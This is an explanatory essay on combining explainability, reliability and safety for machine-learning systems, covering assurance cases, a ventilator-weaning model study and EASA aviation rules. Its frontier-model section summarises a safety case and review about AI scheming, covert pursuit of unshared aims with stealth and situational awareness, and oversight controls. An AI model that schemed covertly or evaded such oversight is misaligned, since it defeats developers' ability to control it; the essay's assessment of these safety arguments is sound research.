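# Explainability, reliability assessment and AI safety: can one framework serve all three?

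## What explainability, reliability and safety each mean

Engineers, regulators and users want artificial-intelligence systems to be explainable, reliable and safe. Explainability concerns why a system produces its outputs, reliability concerns how often it fails, and safety concerns whether it exposes anyone to an unacceptable risk of harm. Separate groups of specialists have studied each property, using their own methods but, confusingly, many of the same words. Machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, has brought these groups together, and some researchers now want a single framework for all three properties, though they do not all mean the same thing by "framework".

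### Three questions about one system

Explainability is the degree to which someone can get a true and usable account of why a system produces its outputs. It depends on the audience as well as the model. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, separates developers, who mostly need the logic of the whole model to improve its design, from end users, who need to understand single decisions. For example, a radiologist may want to know why a program that reads chest X-rays flagged a particular film for suspected pneumonia. A heat map laid over the film might satisfy the radiologist, help the engineer a little and mean nothing to the patient. An account can be a picture, a text or a set of rules, and it can be useful without being true.

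Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, over a stated period or number of uses, in stated conditions. That probability describes the model and its conditions of use together, so a hospital that hears a model misses 2 pneumonias in every 100 learns little unless it also knows which patients and scanners the figure covers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that if the operator changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, someone has to retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

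Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and it depends on the whole system and its setting. Suppose a radiologist at one hospital reads every film the same day, whether or not the X-ray program flags it, while staff at another hospital send unflagged patients home. The software and its miss rate are the same at both, but the risk is much larger at the second. To assess safety, someone estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, then judges whether the risk is acceptable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) stress in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this judgement goes beyond engineering because it raises moral and political questions.

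In practice, the boundaries between the three are less clear. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it through invalid reasoning, so their idea of reliability includes part of explainability. The US standards institute NIST has changed how it classifies explainability. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) placed it under how people perceive AI systems, separate from the technical attributes. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) put it in a single list with reliability and safety.

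### The working vocabulary

For engineers, a *failure* is an event. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the point at which a system's service departs from correct service, and traces it back to an error, and the error to a fault. For example, a typing slip in an address book is a fault, which lies dormant until someone uses the entry. The wrong address on a parcel label is then an error, a bad state inside the system. The delivery service fails only when the parcel reaches the wrong house, so a postal worker who spots the mistake in time can prevent the failure.

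A *hazard* is a state that can lead to harm, such as a wet floor, whether or not anybody slips on it. Failures and hazards overlap, but either can occur without the other. A lift stuck at the ground floor with its doors open has failed but endangers nobody. Leveson (2003) points out in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that serious accidents have happened with every component working as specified.

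The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will receive in use. A claim about a system's reliability depends on this profile. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) sketches a profile for a self-driving car's vision model, with 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. The paper attaches a required performance to each condition, and in its example the model should recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night. If pedestrians are equally common in all four conditions, a model that just meets the requirement recognises 88% of them overall (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 85%). If the car is used only at night, the same model recognises 85%.

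*Robustness* is how little a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. A robust kitchen scale gives the same reading wherever the bowl sits on the plate, but that reading may still be 20 grams too high, so a robust device isn't necessarily correct. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by the largest disturbance to a given input at which the model still answers correctly. NIST uses the word more broadly, for a system that maintains its performance across many circumstances, including unanticipated uses.

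*Verification* checks a product against its specification, and *validation* checks whether the product meets the need behind the specification. If a customer gives a locksmith the wrong key and the locksmith copies it exactly, the copy passes verification but fails validation. Machine learning makes this kind of mistake easy because the training data in effect describe how the model should behave, a point that *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) takes from the software researcher Kästner. The learned behaviour can therefore be wrong even if the learning algorithm has no bugs.

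An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. For example, a landlord makes a small assurance case by claiming that a boiler is fit to use, producing a gas engineer's certificate and a working carbon-monoxide alarm, and explaining why those two things are enough.

### Reading a model, explaining it afterwards, taking it apart

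People can get an explanation of a model in three different ways, and much of the disagreement about explainability comes from failing to distinguish them.

Some models are simple enough to understand by reading them. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, suggest testing this by asking whether a person could work out the model's outputs from its inputs in reasonable time. A lending rule that approves anyone with an income above some threshold and no recent default would pass. The rule is its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation to check against it. A set of if-then rules can still fail the test, because rule sets learned from complicated data can be too long for anyone to follow.

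For models that nobody can read, researchers construct a *post-hoc explanation* after training. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, explains one decision at a time. For a loan application, it alters the details many times, records the model's output for each variant, and fits a simple model to those results. The simple model may indicate that income mattered most for this applicant. Because it is an approximation, it may lack *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the original model actually computes. Ward and Habli warn that even a close approximation can mislead, partly because several very different explanations may fit the same model about equally well. Pan and colleagues note that the step-by-step reasoning a language model prints before its answer can also be unfaithful to the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is right.

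*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A network is a very long series of arithmetic operations, and researchers can inspect all of them, but almost none are labelled. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable and propose how those patterns combine. They then alter one pattern and check whether the output changes as the proposal predicts. Unlike LIME, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs, this work requires access to the model's internals.

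Sources define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. Ward and Habli use "interpretability" as the general term and keep "explainable" for post-hoc methods. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for what the output means to the user. In its broad sense, "explainability" covers all three ways of getting an account.

### Where the fields came from

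System safety grew out of the American ballistic-missile programmes of the 1950s. Leveson recounts that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one silo accident, the designers had planned the lift's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and had not considered that the crew would have to lower it after a drill. The missile fell the last five feet and wrecked the silo. In today's terms, the oversight looks like a failure of validation. Such losses convinced the military that it could not keep waiting for accidents before fixing their causes. The US Air Force published its first system-safety specification in 1962, and a general standard, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969.

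Reliability engineers working on computers worried instead about how to keep a machine delivering correct results when some of its parts broke. By 1967 Avižienis had combined spare components with error detection, diagnosis and recovery in the idea of a fault-tolerant system. A joint committee began work on common terms in 1980, and the taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues grew out of that work. The taxonomy lists reliability ("continuity of correct service") and safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences) as separate attributes of a dependable system, along with availability, integrity and maintainability. It leaves out explainability, most likely because engineers at the time could take for granted that a person had written the design and others could read it.

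Early AI programs called expert systems applied hand-written rules and laid out their reasoning for inspection. Neural networks did not, so researchers started trying to recover rules from them. Ward's *Interpretability techniques* lists a 1995 survey of these attempts. The field grew quickly once deep networks spread in the 2010s.

The older fields relied on a written design and a full specification. Kuwajima and colleagues, who describe conventional development as a sequence of requirement, design and verification, point out that a learned model has no written design, because training sets its parameters and no engineer could specify them by hand. Often it has no full specification either. Developers commonly split one dataset into training and test data, so the test data resembles the training data, but its relation to what the system will meet on the road is unknown. Kuwajima and colleagues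 propose treating carefully specified test data as the requirement and training data as the design. This is sensible, but it moves the difficulty to specifying the data, and *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that surveys of the field still count specifying training data as an open challenge.

With ordinary software, a user's representative could use the written design to learn why the program acted as it did, a tester could use it to decide which cases to try, and a safety analyst could use it to work out how an input might lead to a dangerous output. Without a written design, all three lose that source of information, which gives testers and safety analysts a reason to look to explanation methods for a substitute.

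Narteni (2025) writes in her doctoral thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Reliability Assessment Methods for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, that "a completely unified vision" of explainable and reliable AI "is still little investigated". This is modest evidence, because she makes the remark to motivate her own project and does not base it on a systematic count of the literature. The remark also covers only two of the three properties. Safety enters her thesis mainly through the applications, such as avoiding collisions between vehicles.

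### Three senses of "one framework"

In the weakest sense, a framework is a shared set of requirements. It covers all three properties, and the developer can meet each requirement with separate evidence. A hospital buying the X-ray program might require a heat map for every flagged film, a measured miss rate and a register of hazards. NIST's list works this way, and so does *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), which proposes explainability checkpoints within the clinical-safety standards that England's health service already uses. Such a list is comparatively easy to agree on because it doesn't specify how the properties relate to one another. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics on its list one at a time will not make a system trustworthy.

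With a shared argument, the hospital would have to do more than complete a checklist. It would have to argue from the evidence that the program is acceptable here because misses are rare and because the heat map helps the radiologist catch a good share of the wrong flags. Someone could challenge either reason. If radiologists trust the heat map even when it is unfaithful, the argument has a gap, although every item on the checklist is in place. Ward and Habli present their argument about interpretability as one part of a wider assurance case of this sort.

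The most ambitious sense of "one framework" is a shared object or measure from which all three properties follow. Narteni gives a small example, starting with a classifier made of readable if-then rules. She applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of plausible labels for each case instead of just one. The method scores how badly each candidate label fits a case, uses a separate batch of known cases to find a cut-off, and keeps every label that scores below it. For a chosen error rate ε, the true label falls outside the set in at most a share ε of cases, provided that new cases come from the same source as the known ones. Narteni then picks out the region of inputs where the set contains only the label of interest, for instance "no collision", and learns new rules that describe the region. Together, the region and its rules provide a readable account, an error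 bound and a description of a safe situation. However, the bound applies to the region, which the new rules only approximate, and her setting is limited to tabular data with two possible labels.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come close to a shared measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, but they leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools, and divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their safety score is 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation), that is, one minus the chance that the agent breaks a constraint times the average severity when it does. An agent that commits a violation of the worst grade, with a severity of 1, in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4%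 of tasks. Few operators would regard the two as equally safe. Including safety in the overall average, they argue, would hide rare catastrophes, so they treat any decline in safety as a separate hard constraint.

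## The view that one assurance case can hold all three

An assurance case can cover explainability, reliability and safety without measuring them on a common scale. Engineers start from the claim that a system is acceptably safe in its setting, break that claim into smaller ones, and support each with whatever kind of evidence suits it. Explainability and reliability then matter for what they contribute to the safety claim.

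The best reason to work this way is that evidence about one property often leaves a gap that evidence about another can help close. Take the X-ray program that misses 2 pneumonias in every 100. Suppose the sickest patients in the test data had their films taken on a portable scanner, and the program learned to recognise that scanner's label in the corner of the film. The miss rate would be accurate for that hospital but of almost no use for the next one. A heat map highlighting the label could alert the engineers to the problem, but it couldn't show how often the program will go wrong elsewhere. Neither the heat map nor the miss rate would show what happens to a patient the program fails to flag.

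In an assurance case, hazard analysis establishes which errors are dangerous and how rare they need to be. Testing measures how often those errors occur on the test films, and the explanation gives some reason to believe the rate will hold on new films.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure called AMLAS, developed at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, covering the scope of the safety claim, the requirements on the learned component, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. The worked example is a road-sign detector for a self-driving car. A missed stop sign could send the car into a junction at speed, and a sign meant only for traffic leaving a motorway could make it brake on the main carriageway. Engineers turn such hazards into requirements on the detector and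 then on its data. If verification shows that the detector breaks a requirement in some conditions, they return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish assuring safety from making claims about reliability or performance, because safety depends on the setting. A reliability figure can still be used as evidence in the assurance case, supporting a safety claim that explains why the figure is good enough. The method is for conventional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and does not cover large language models.

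### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. A rectangle holds a *goal*, a claim such as "the X-ray program is acceptably safe for sorting films at this hospital". A *context* box records what the engineers take for granted in making the claim, for instance that a radiologist reads every film the same day. A slanted box holds a *strategy*, which explains how the engineers split the goal into smaller ones, perhaps one for each hazard. At the bottom, a circle holds a *solution*, which points to evidence such as a test report. Solid arrows run from a claim to its support, hollow arrows to its context, and a small diamond marks a claim that still needs work.

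The notation records an argument as boxes and arrows, so a critic can point to the one that fails. It does not check the argument, so a tidy diagram can still rest on a bad test report.

A GSN *pattern* is a tree with blanks, which engineers can reuse for different systems. Ward and Habli's pattern starts from the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and the user has to fill in which model, what "interpretable" means and what the context is. Three branches support the claim:

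- **Right method.** The method gives the kind of account the user needs, and the account is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context.** The account reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting. A doctor may need one beside every diagnosis, whereas a self-driving car may only need to supply one after an incident.
- **Right format.** The audience can understand the account in the form they get it.

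Their example is a system for diagnosing eye disease that the AI company DeepMind published in 2018. One neural network turns a retinal scan into a map of the tissues, and a second uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. For the method branch, Ward and Habli point out that clinicians work in much the same order, so they can follow the system's logic. For the context branch, clinicians get the map in the clinic with each diagnosis. For the format branch, clinicians already know how to read this kind of map.

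Ward and Habli argue that the two-step account is faithful by definition, because it describes the system's actual structure. That is right, but the account has limits. A clinician can compare the map with the scan and catch a diagnosis that rests on a bad map. But if the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician learns only that the second network's diagnosis differs from their own, since neither network is interpretable (as Ward and Habli acknowledge). The evidence in their argument tree consists of the map and the system's structure, and includes no trial of whether clinicians catch more errors when they have the map. This branch of the tree would need such a trial before it could add much support to a safety case. Ward and Habli also do not establish the link between a system's safety properties and the interpretability it needs, which they leave for later work.

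### A model for taking patients off ventilators

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, develop that link further. Their model is for intensive-care patients who need a ventilator, connected to a tube in the windpipe, to breathe. If doctors remove the tube (extubation) too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The model uses 25 items from a patient's record to predict whether they will be ready within the next hour, and the team trained it on MIMIC-III, a freely available database of critical-care records.

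The team first compared six kinds of model by AUC, the probability that a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who is ready and one who isn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simpler method that people can often read directly, and 0.808 for a decision tree. Jia and colleagues say they would prefer a readable model if it performed about as well. Here it didn't, so they chose the network and accepted that they would have to explain it afterwards.

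The AUC is the closest the study comes to a reliability figure, but it falls short because it does not give the error rate at the threshold where the model would advise a doctor. It also describes only the patients in the database, and Jia and colleagues warn that patients at the hospital where a model will be used can differ greatly from those in its training data.

#### Which patients to learn from

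The next decision was whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that doctors had to put the tube back within 48 hours. Some of these patients probably came off the ventilator too soon, so their records could teach the model to recommend extubation too early. The team trained one network with these records and one without, and overall accuracy barely differed. They then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. Only the network trained without the failed cases correctly recommended keeping the tube in.

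To find out why, they used *influence functions*, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training record counted for slightly more. For a training record z and a test record t, the estimate is:

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a record, and ∇L is how that error responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current parameters. The part −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the parameters would shift if z had more weight, and multiplying by ∇L(t) estimates how that shift would change the error on the test patient. A positive result means that more weight on z makes the prediction for t worse. With this formula, nobody has to retrain the model thousands of times, leaving out one record each time.

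Three of the 15 most harmful training records came from patients whose extubation had failed. Among the most influential failed cases, more were harmful than helpful. The team excluded the whole group and kept the first network.

This evidence is fairly thin. It concerns one test patient, chosen because the networks disagreed, and only 3 of the 15 most harmful records came from patients whose extubation failed. That proportion is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the training data such records make up. The decision still looks reasonable, mainly because the medical literature had already suggested that some failures come from removing the tube too early. The influence scores added a little support to what the team already suspected. Reporting how each network performs on patients whose extubation failed would be a more direct check, since those are the patients a premature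 prediction would hurt.

#### Whether the model uses sensible information

The team used DeepLIFT to rank the finished network's 25 inputs. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input, and gives each input a score for its share of the difference in output. For the reference, the team took an artificial record with every input at its minimum, and they averaged the scores over the whole dataset.

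The top five were the patient's level of sedation, the fraction of oxygen in the air supply, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. The team compared this ranking with a published checklist for weaning patients and with the views of clinicians, and it was consistent with both.

A bad ranking, such as one with ethnicity in second place, would have been a serious warning that needed investigation. A good ranking is weaker evidence, because oxygen could rank highly even if the network responded to it in the wrong direction, and the network could use sensible inputs on average but odd ones for a small group of patients. The ranking must also be faithful to the network, which takes separate experiments to establish.

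#### Where the evidence sits

Jia and colleagues put all this into a GSN tree. Its top goal is that the model meets the requirement for timely extubation, and its strategy is to support that goal with an argument for each phase of development.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AUC scores for six kinds of model | The choice of model weighed performance against explainability | Supported |
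| The same AUC scores | The model performs well | Supported, by a comparison with other models |
| Influence scores for one test patient | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Supported, but the wider claim about training needs more evidence |
| Ranking of inputs, with literature and clinicians' opinion | The model relies on valid clinical associations | Supported |
| Altered records for one patient | The model is robust | Supported for that patient only |
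| None in this study | The data are accurate, complete, balanced and relevant | Left open |
| None in this study | The software is correctly built and gives repeatable results | Left open |

The explanation methods provide evidence for claims about training, clinical validity and robustness as well as meeting a separate demand for explainability, which is good support for the shared argument. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the tree. They say that the evidence would not justify using the model on patients and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They add that explanations only describe what a model does, so clinicians still have to judge whether it is right.

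### Testing the robustness step

The robustness claim rests on *counterfactuals*, altered versions of a patient's record for which the model gives the opposite answer. For a 78-year-old woman, the network gives a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means she should stay on the ventilator. The tool DiCE produced three altered records that lower the score to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Two change five inputs and one changes nine. Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five inputs have to change to flip the prediction, and that this shows robustness for this patient. They add that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust, and mark the claim as needing more work.

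Even for the one patient, finding a counterfactual doesn't show robustness unless the search has ruled out every smaller change. Suppose the smallest change that flips the prediction has size d. If a search finds a change of size 5 that flips it, then d is at most 5, but robustness requires showing that d is *at least* some number. Jia and colleagues say that a tool for this purpose must produce counterfactuals close to the original record. But DiCE is also designed to produce plausible and varied records, and nothing in the study indicates that the search was exhaustive.

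The three altered records give a reason to doubt that five is the minimum. All of them lower one airway-pressure setting from 10 to 5, change the ventilator's mode and record a successful breathing trial. The study doesn't report whether those three changes alone would flip the prediction. If they would, the minimum is three or fewer.

It is also unclear whether a higher count would be better. A patient who has just passed a breathing trial is more likely to be ready, so a model should respond to that one input. Counting inputs doesn't distinguish a sensible response from a fragile one. A doctor would worry about a prediction that flips because a heart-rate reading moved by one beat, and in that case the size of the change matters more than the number of inputs.

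Better evidence could take the same place in the tree. Jia and colleagues suggest repeating the search for many patients and calculating a robustness score from the distances. That would help with the reliance on a single patient, though each distance would still be only an upper limit. They also mention formal methods, which can assess the robustness of some networks by mathematical proof. A proof that no change below a certain size flips the prediction would supply the missing lower limit.

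### Stricter rules for the links

Faults like this one are easy to miss in an ordinary assurance case, because engineers often accept a link if the smaller claims merely make the larger one plausible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules in *Assurance 2.0*. Wherever possible, the smaller claims should guarantee the larger one. If they don't, engineers have to add a *side claim* that closes the gap and find evidence for it.

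In the ventilator case, getting from "these altered records each change at least five inputs" to "the model is robust" would take at least two side claims: that no smaller change flips the prediction, and that this patient is typical of the patients the model will be used on. No evidence supports either. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case will have such gaps early in development. They suggest filling each gap with a dummy side claim as a reminder that something is missing.

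They also want engineers to ask how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinically valid network would rank its inputs sensibly 90% of the time. If a flawed network would also do so 60% of the time, the ranking scores only 0.2 (0.3 / 1.5). If the flawed network would do so 5% of the time, the ranking scores about 0.89. The ranking's value as evidence therefore depends heavily on how often flawed networks produce sensible rankings, which the ventilator study doesn't examine. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise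 against putting real numbers into the formula and think that "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough. Combining many such judgements into confidence in the top claim is a further problem.

Finally, the engineers have to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the argument. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or doesn't bear on the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The possibility of a smaller counterfactual is an undercutting defeater, whereas finding one would be a rebutting defeater for the figure of five. A case passes if the engineers have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some other doubts can remain if someone has examined and accepted them. Searching for defeaters guards against confirmation bias, a natural risk for a team whose job is to argue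 that its own system is safe. It also makes the case more work to build, and it depends on people thinking of the right doubts.

### Whether anyone understands the case

A case could satisfy all these rules even if the person who signs it has only a vague idea of what it says. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, thinks this is becoming more likely as AI tools write more of the documents. Psychologists have found that people often believe they understand something complicated until they have to explain it step by step, and a fluent, well-organised safety case could easily encourage that mistake. Bloomfield therefore wants assessors to treat human understanding as something a safety case must demonstrate.

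The proposal draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that understanding a topic includes being able to use what one knows to reason and act. She also holds that understanding often relies on useful simplifications that are not literally true, which she calls felicitous falsehoods. The London Underground map, for example, helps passengers because it badly distorts distances. Safety cases contain many such simplifications. In the ventilator case, "the network relies mainly on sedation and oxygen" is an average that won't hold for every patient, and someone has to judge whether it is true enough for the decision at hand.

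Bloomfield proposes two documents. An *Understanding Basis* is an argument, in the style of Assurance 2.0, that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. It covers how the argument is tied to evidence, what it simplifies and what doubts remain. In a *Personal Understanding Statement*, the decision-maker sets out what they understand and why it is enough. Bloomfield suggests testing the decision-maker, for example by showing them a plausible but faulty output from an automated tool, or by asking them to defend the case without the tool's help. Bloomfield describes the proposal as preliminary.

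This gives explainability a second role in the shared argument. In the ventilator tree, explanations are evidence about the model, while Bloomfield is concerned with whether the decision-maker can use the whole argument, including the parts about testing and hazards. A hospital director should be able to say, for instance, what happens to the case if the hospital's patients are much older than those in MIMIC-III. Such understanding will always have limits. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) argues that organisations should accept this, state what they don't know and make a named person responsible for it.

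### Trying it on frontier models

Frontier language models make every part of this harder. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give three reasons. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list them in advance. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so developers often argue instead that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces. And when a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may change that model after the safety case is finished. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates in which test results, evidence about a model's internal mechanisms, expert judgement, formal proofs and records from actual use can all support claims in the same tree.

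Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly works towards aims that its developers don't share. The case argued that the company's models lacked the abilities to cause severe harm this way inside Google. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) summarises an outside review of the case, led by Stephen Barrett. The reviewers judged the argument unsound because it left serious doubts unresolved, including some that DeepMind's own researchers had raised. The tests used artificial tasks instead of real deployment, and gave only weak support for the claims that the models lacked expert-level stealth and a basic awareness of their own situation. The case also relied on oversight within Google, so it was partly an argument about Google's controls, although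 DeepMind presented it as an argument about the models' limits.

This summary comes from the reviewers' side, but the episode is still a fair example of what a structured argument is good for. DeepMind had published its claims in a form that let outsiders identify which ones lacked support, although identifying those claims doesn't supply the missing support.

In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues reported a trial of Bloomfield's two documents. In the trial, RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people, wants an AI agent based on DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts who build the safety case and the manager who has to decide. They first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case but couldn't, because it covered use inside Google, whose oversight RobotCorp would not get with the model. The reviewers had also taken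 "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million.

The team could not make a case for the original plan. They limited the agent to one department, added controls to the design, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. Barrett and colleagues consider this the main result, because trying to show sufficient understanding changed both the system and the decision. The result is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the method, because one of the paper's authors had devised the method and no second team used an ordinary safety case for comparison. An ordinary review might have led to the same changes.

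Much of the RobotCorp case was also unfinished. The new controls had not been implemented, so the team had no evidence that they worked and did not assess the remaining risk. The top claim included a target of 1 in 10,000 that nobody had derived.

For the Personal Understanding Statement, the team wrote tests of whether the manager could explain the case, reason through it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. Writing the statement made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped build, which is some evidence that the exercise is useful. Nobody then took the tests, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands a safety case from one who has only read it, or whether managers who pass make safer decisions.

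## The view that one set of rules can require all three

In an assurance case, the developer largely chooses what to argue. A regulator who deals with many developers usually wants to specify in advance some of what they must all show. Developers can still use an assurance case to demonstrate compliance. Several official frameworks now cover explainability, reliability and safety in one document, though they differ in how much they require and who is supposed to benefit.

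Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance, so this example comes from there. Suppose a supplier offers air traffic controllers a tool that has learned from past flights how fast aircraft climb. When a controller is about to clear an aircraft to a new height, the tool predicts the aircraft's path and warns if it will pass too close to another aircraft.

### EASA's four blocks

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which divides the supplier's work into four blocks. Trustworthiness analysis describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics, and every supplier has to do all of it. AI assurance covers the data, training and testing, and explanations for engineers and investigators. Human factors covers what the controller sees and does, including explanations for controllers.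 Safety risk mitigation adds protection where the supplier can't fully meet the objectives on learning and explanation.

Evidence about reliability is therefore mostly in the second block and evidence about safety mostly in the first, while evidence about explainability is split between the second and third.

EASA also limits how critical the component can be. Aviation engineers grade a component by what could happen if it failed, from A for a catastrophe down to D for a minor effect. At first, EASA will accept no learned component that includes an item graded A or B, or the equivalent grades in air traffic management. If the model learned from unlabelled data, only the lowest of these grades is acceptable. EASA sets these limits because there is no agreed way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at the higher grades. A regulator can therefore write a complete set of requirements before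 anyone knows how to satisfy all of them, and EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of its objectives.

The guidance is not yet general law, though EASA said in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. To make the requirements general, EASA (2026) published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will fit the general rules to particular areas such as air operations. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, expected it during 2026. In June, EASA (2026) also published a draft third issue of the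 concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, logic-based systems, and advanced automation that may run with no human user present.

### Explanations for the office and the control room

EASA separates two kinds of explainability. *Development and post-operations explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want details of the model's inner workings. *Operational explainability* is for users such as pilots and controllers, who want to know how the system reached a result, in terms that suit their task.

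For the first group, the supplier has to list who needs explanations and why, and document methods that meet those needs. The explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal bias left over from training and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. For example, an engineer checking the climb tool might find that it relies more on the airline than on the aircraft's weight. Whether today's post-hoc methods are accurate enough for a regulator to require them is a separate problem. EASA describes the methods it lists as illustrative.

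The supplier must also provide a way to log enough data for investigators to reconstruct the tool's inputs and outputs and the controller's response, possibly including voice recordings or images of the workstation. For equipment on an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash. With these logs, an investigator may be able to rerun the same model and study it for weeks, while a controller has only seconds when two aircraft are converging.

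Five of the nine objectives EASA sets for this kind of explainability are about reliability. Each requires the system to estimate its confidence, check that inputs and outputs stay within set limits, or record the results of those checks. A supplier could meet all five without being able to explain any of the system's outputs. For example, a warning that the tool has met a type of aircraft missing from its training data is useful, but it doesn't explain why the tool predicted a particular climb rate.

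The explanation a controller gets depends on how much authority the tool has. EASA gives a very similar tool, which analyses climb profiles to check for conflicts, as an example of its lowest level, 1A. It expects such tools to change the controller's work very little, so the existing rules on interface design are enough. If the supplier adds a recommendation, such as holding the aircraft 1,000 feet lower, the tool helps the controller choose an action and moves to level 1B, even if the underlying model is the same. The supplier then has to consider what explanation the controller needs and when. For engineers and investigators, by contrast, the depth of explanation is expected to depend mainly on how critical the component is.

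EASA treats evidence about the model's performance as a prerequisite for explaining the model. This is sensible because a controller who reads a convincing reason for bad advice may be worse off than one who gets no reason. EASA warns that people may stop checking a system they have come to rely on, and expects such mistakes to become more likely as systems gain authority. It also points out that a good explanation should sometimes reduce trust, for example by warning the controller that the tool has malfunctioned.

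### When a backup has to make up for a poor explanation

The fourth block is for models that nobody can explain or test well enough. After planning the work in the other three, the supplier has to decide whether it has sufficiently covered the explainability and learning objectives. If it hasn't, it must add another layer of protection. EASA makes this more likely for tools with more authority or a more critical job, and also takes relevant experience in service into account. The protection might be a monitor that checks the tool's output and switches to a conventional system when the output looks wrong. Where appropriate, the controller might also be able to switch the tool off.

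Extra protection can make up for gaps in explanation or in evidence about learning, but not for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. A supplier with a poorly understood model might still get approval if it has a good backup, but a supplier that hasn't worked out how its tool could endanger aircraft should not. This limit is reasonable because nobody can judge whether a backup is good enough without knowing which dangers it has to deal with.

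The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a firmer rule. Quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. On this view, explainability is a minimum requirement that no backup can replace. The association also wants people to remain the sole decision-makers, so its members have a professional stake in the answer. But its worry about investigating failures is fair, because a backup may prevent an accident without helping anyone find out why the model went wrong.

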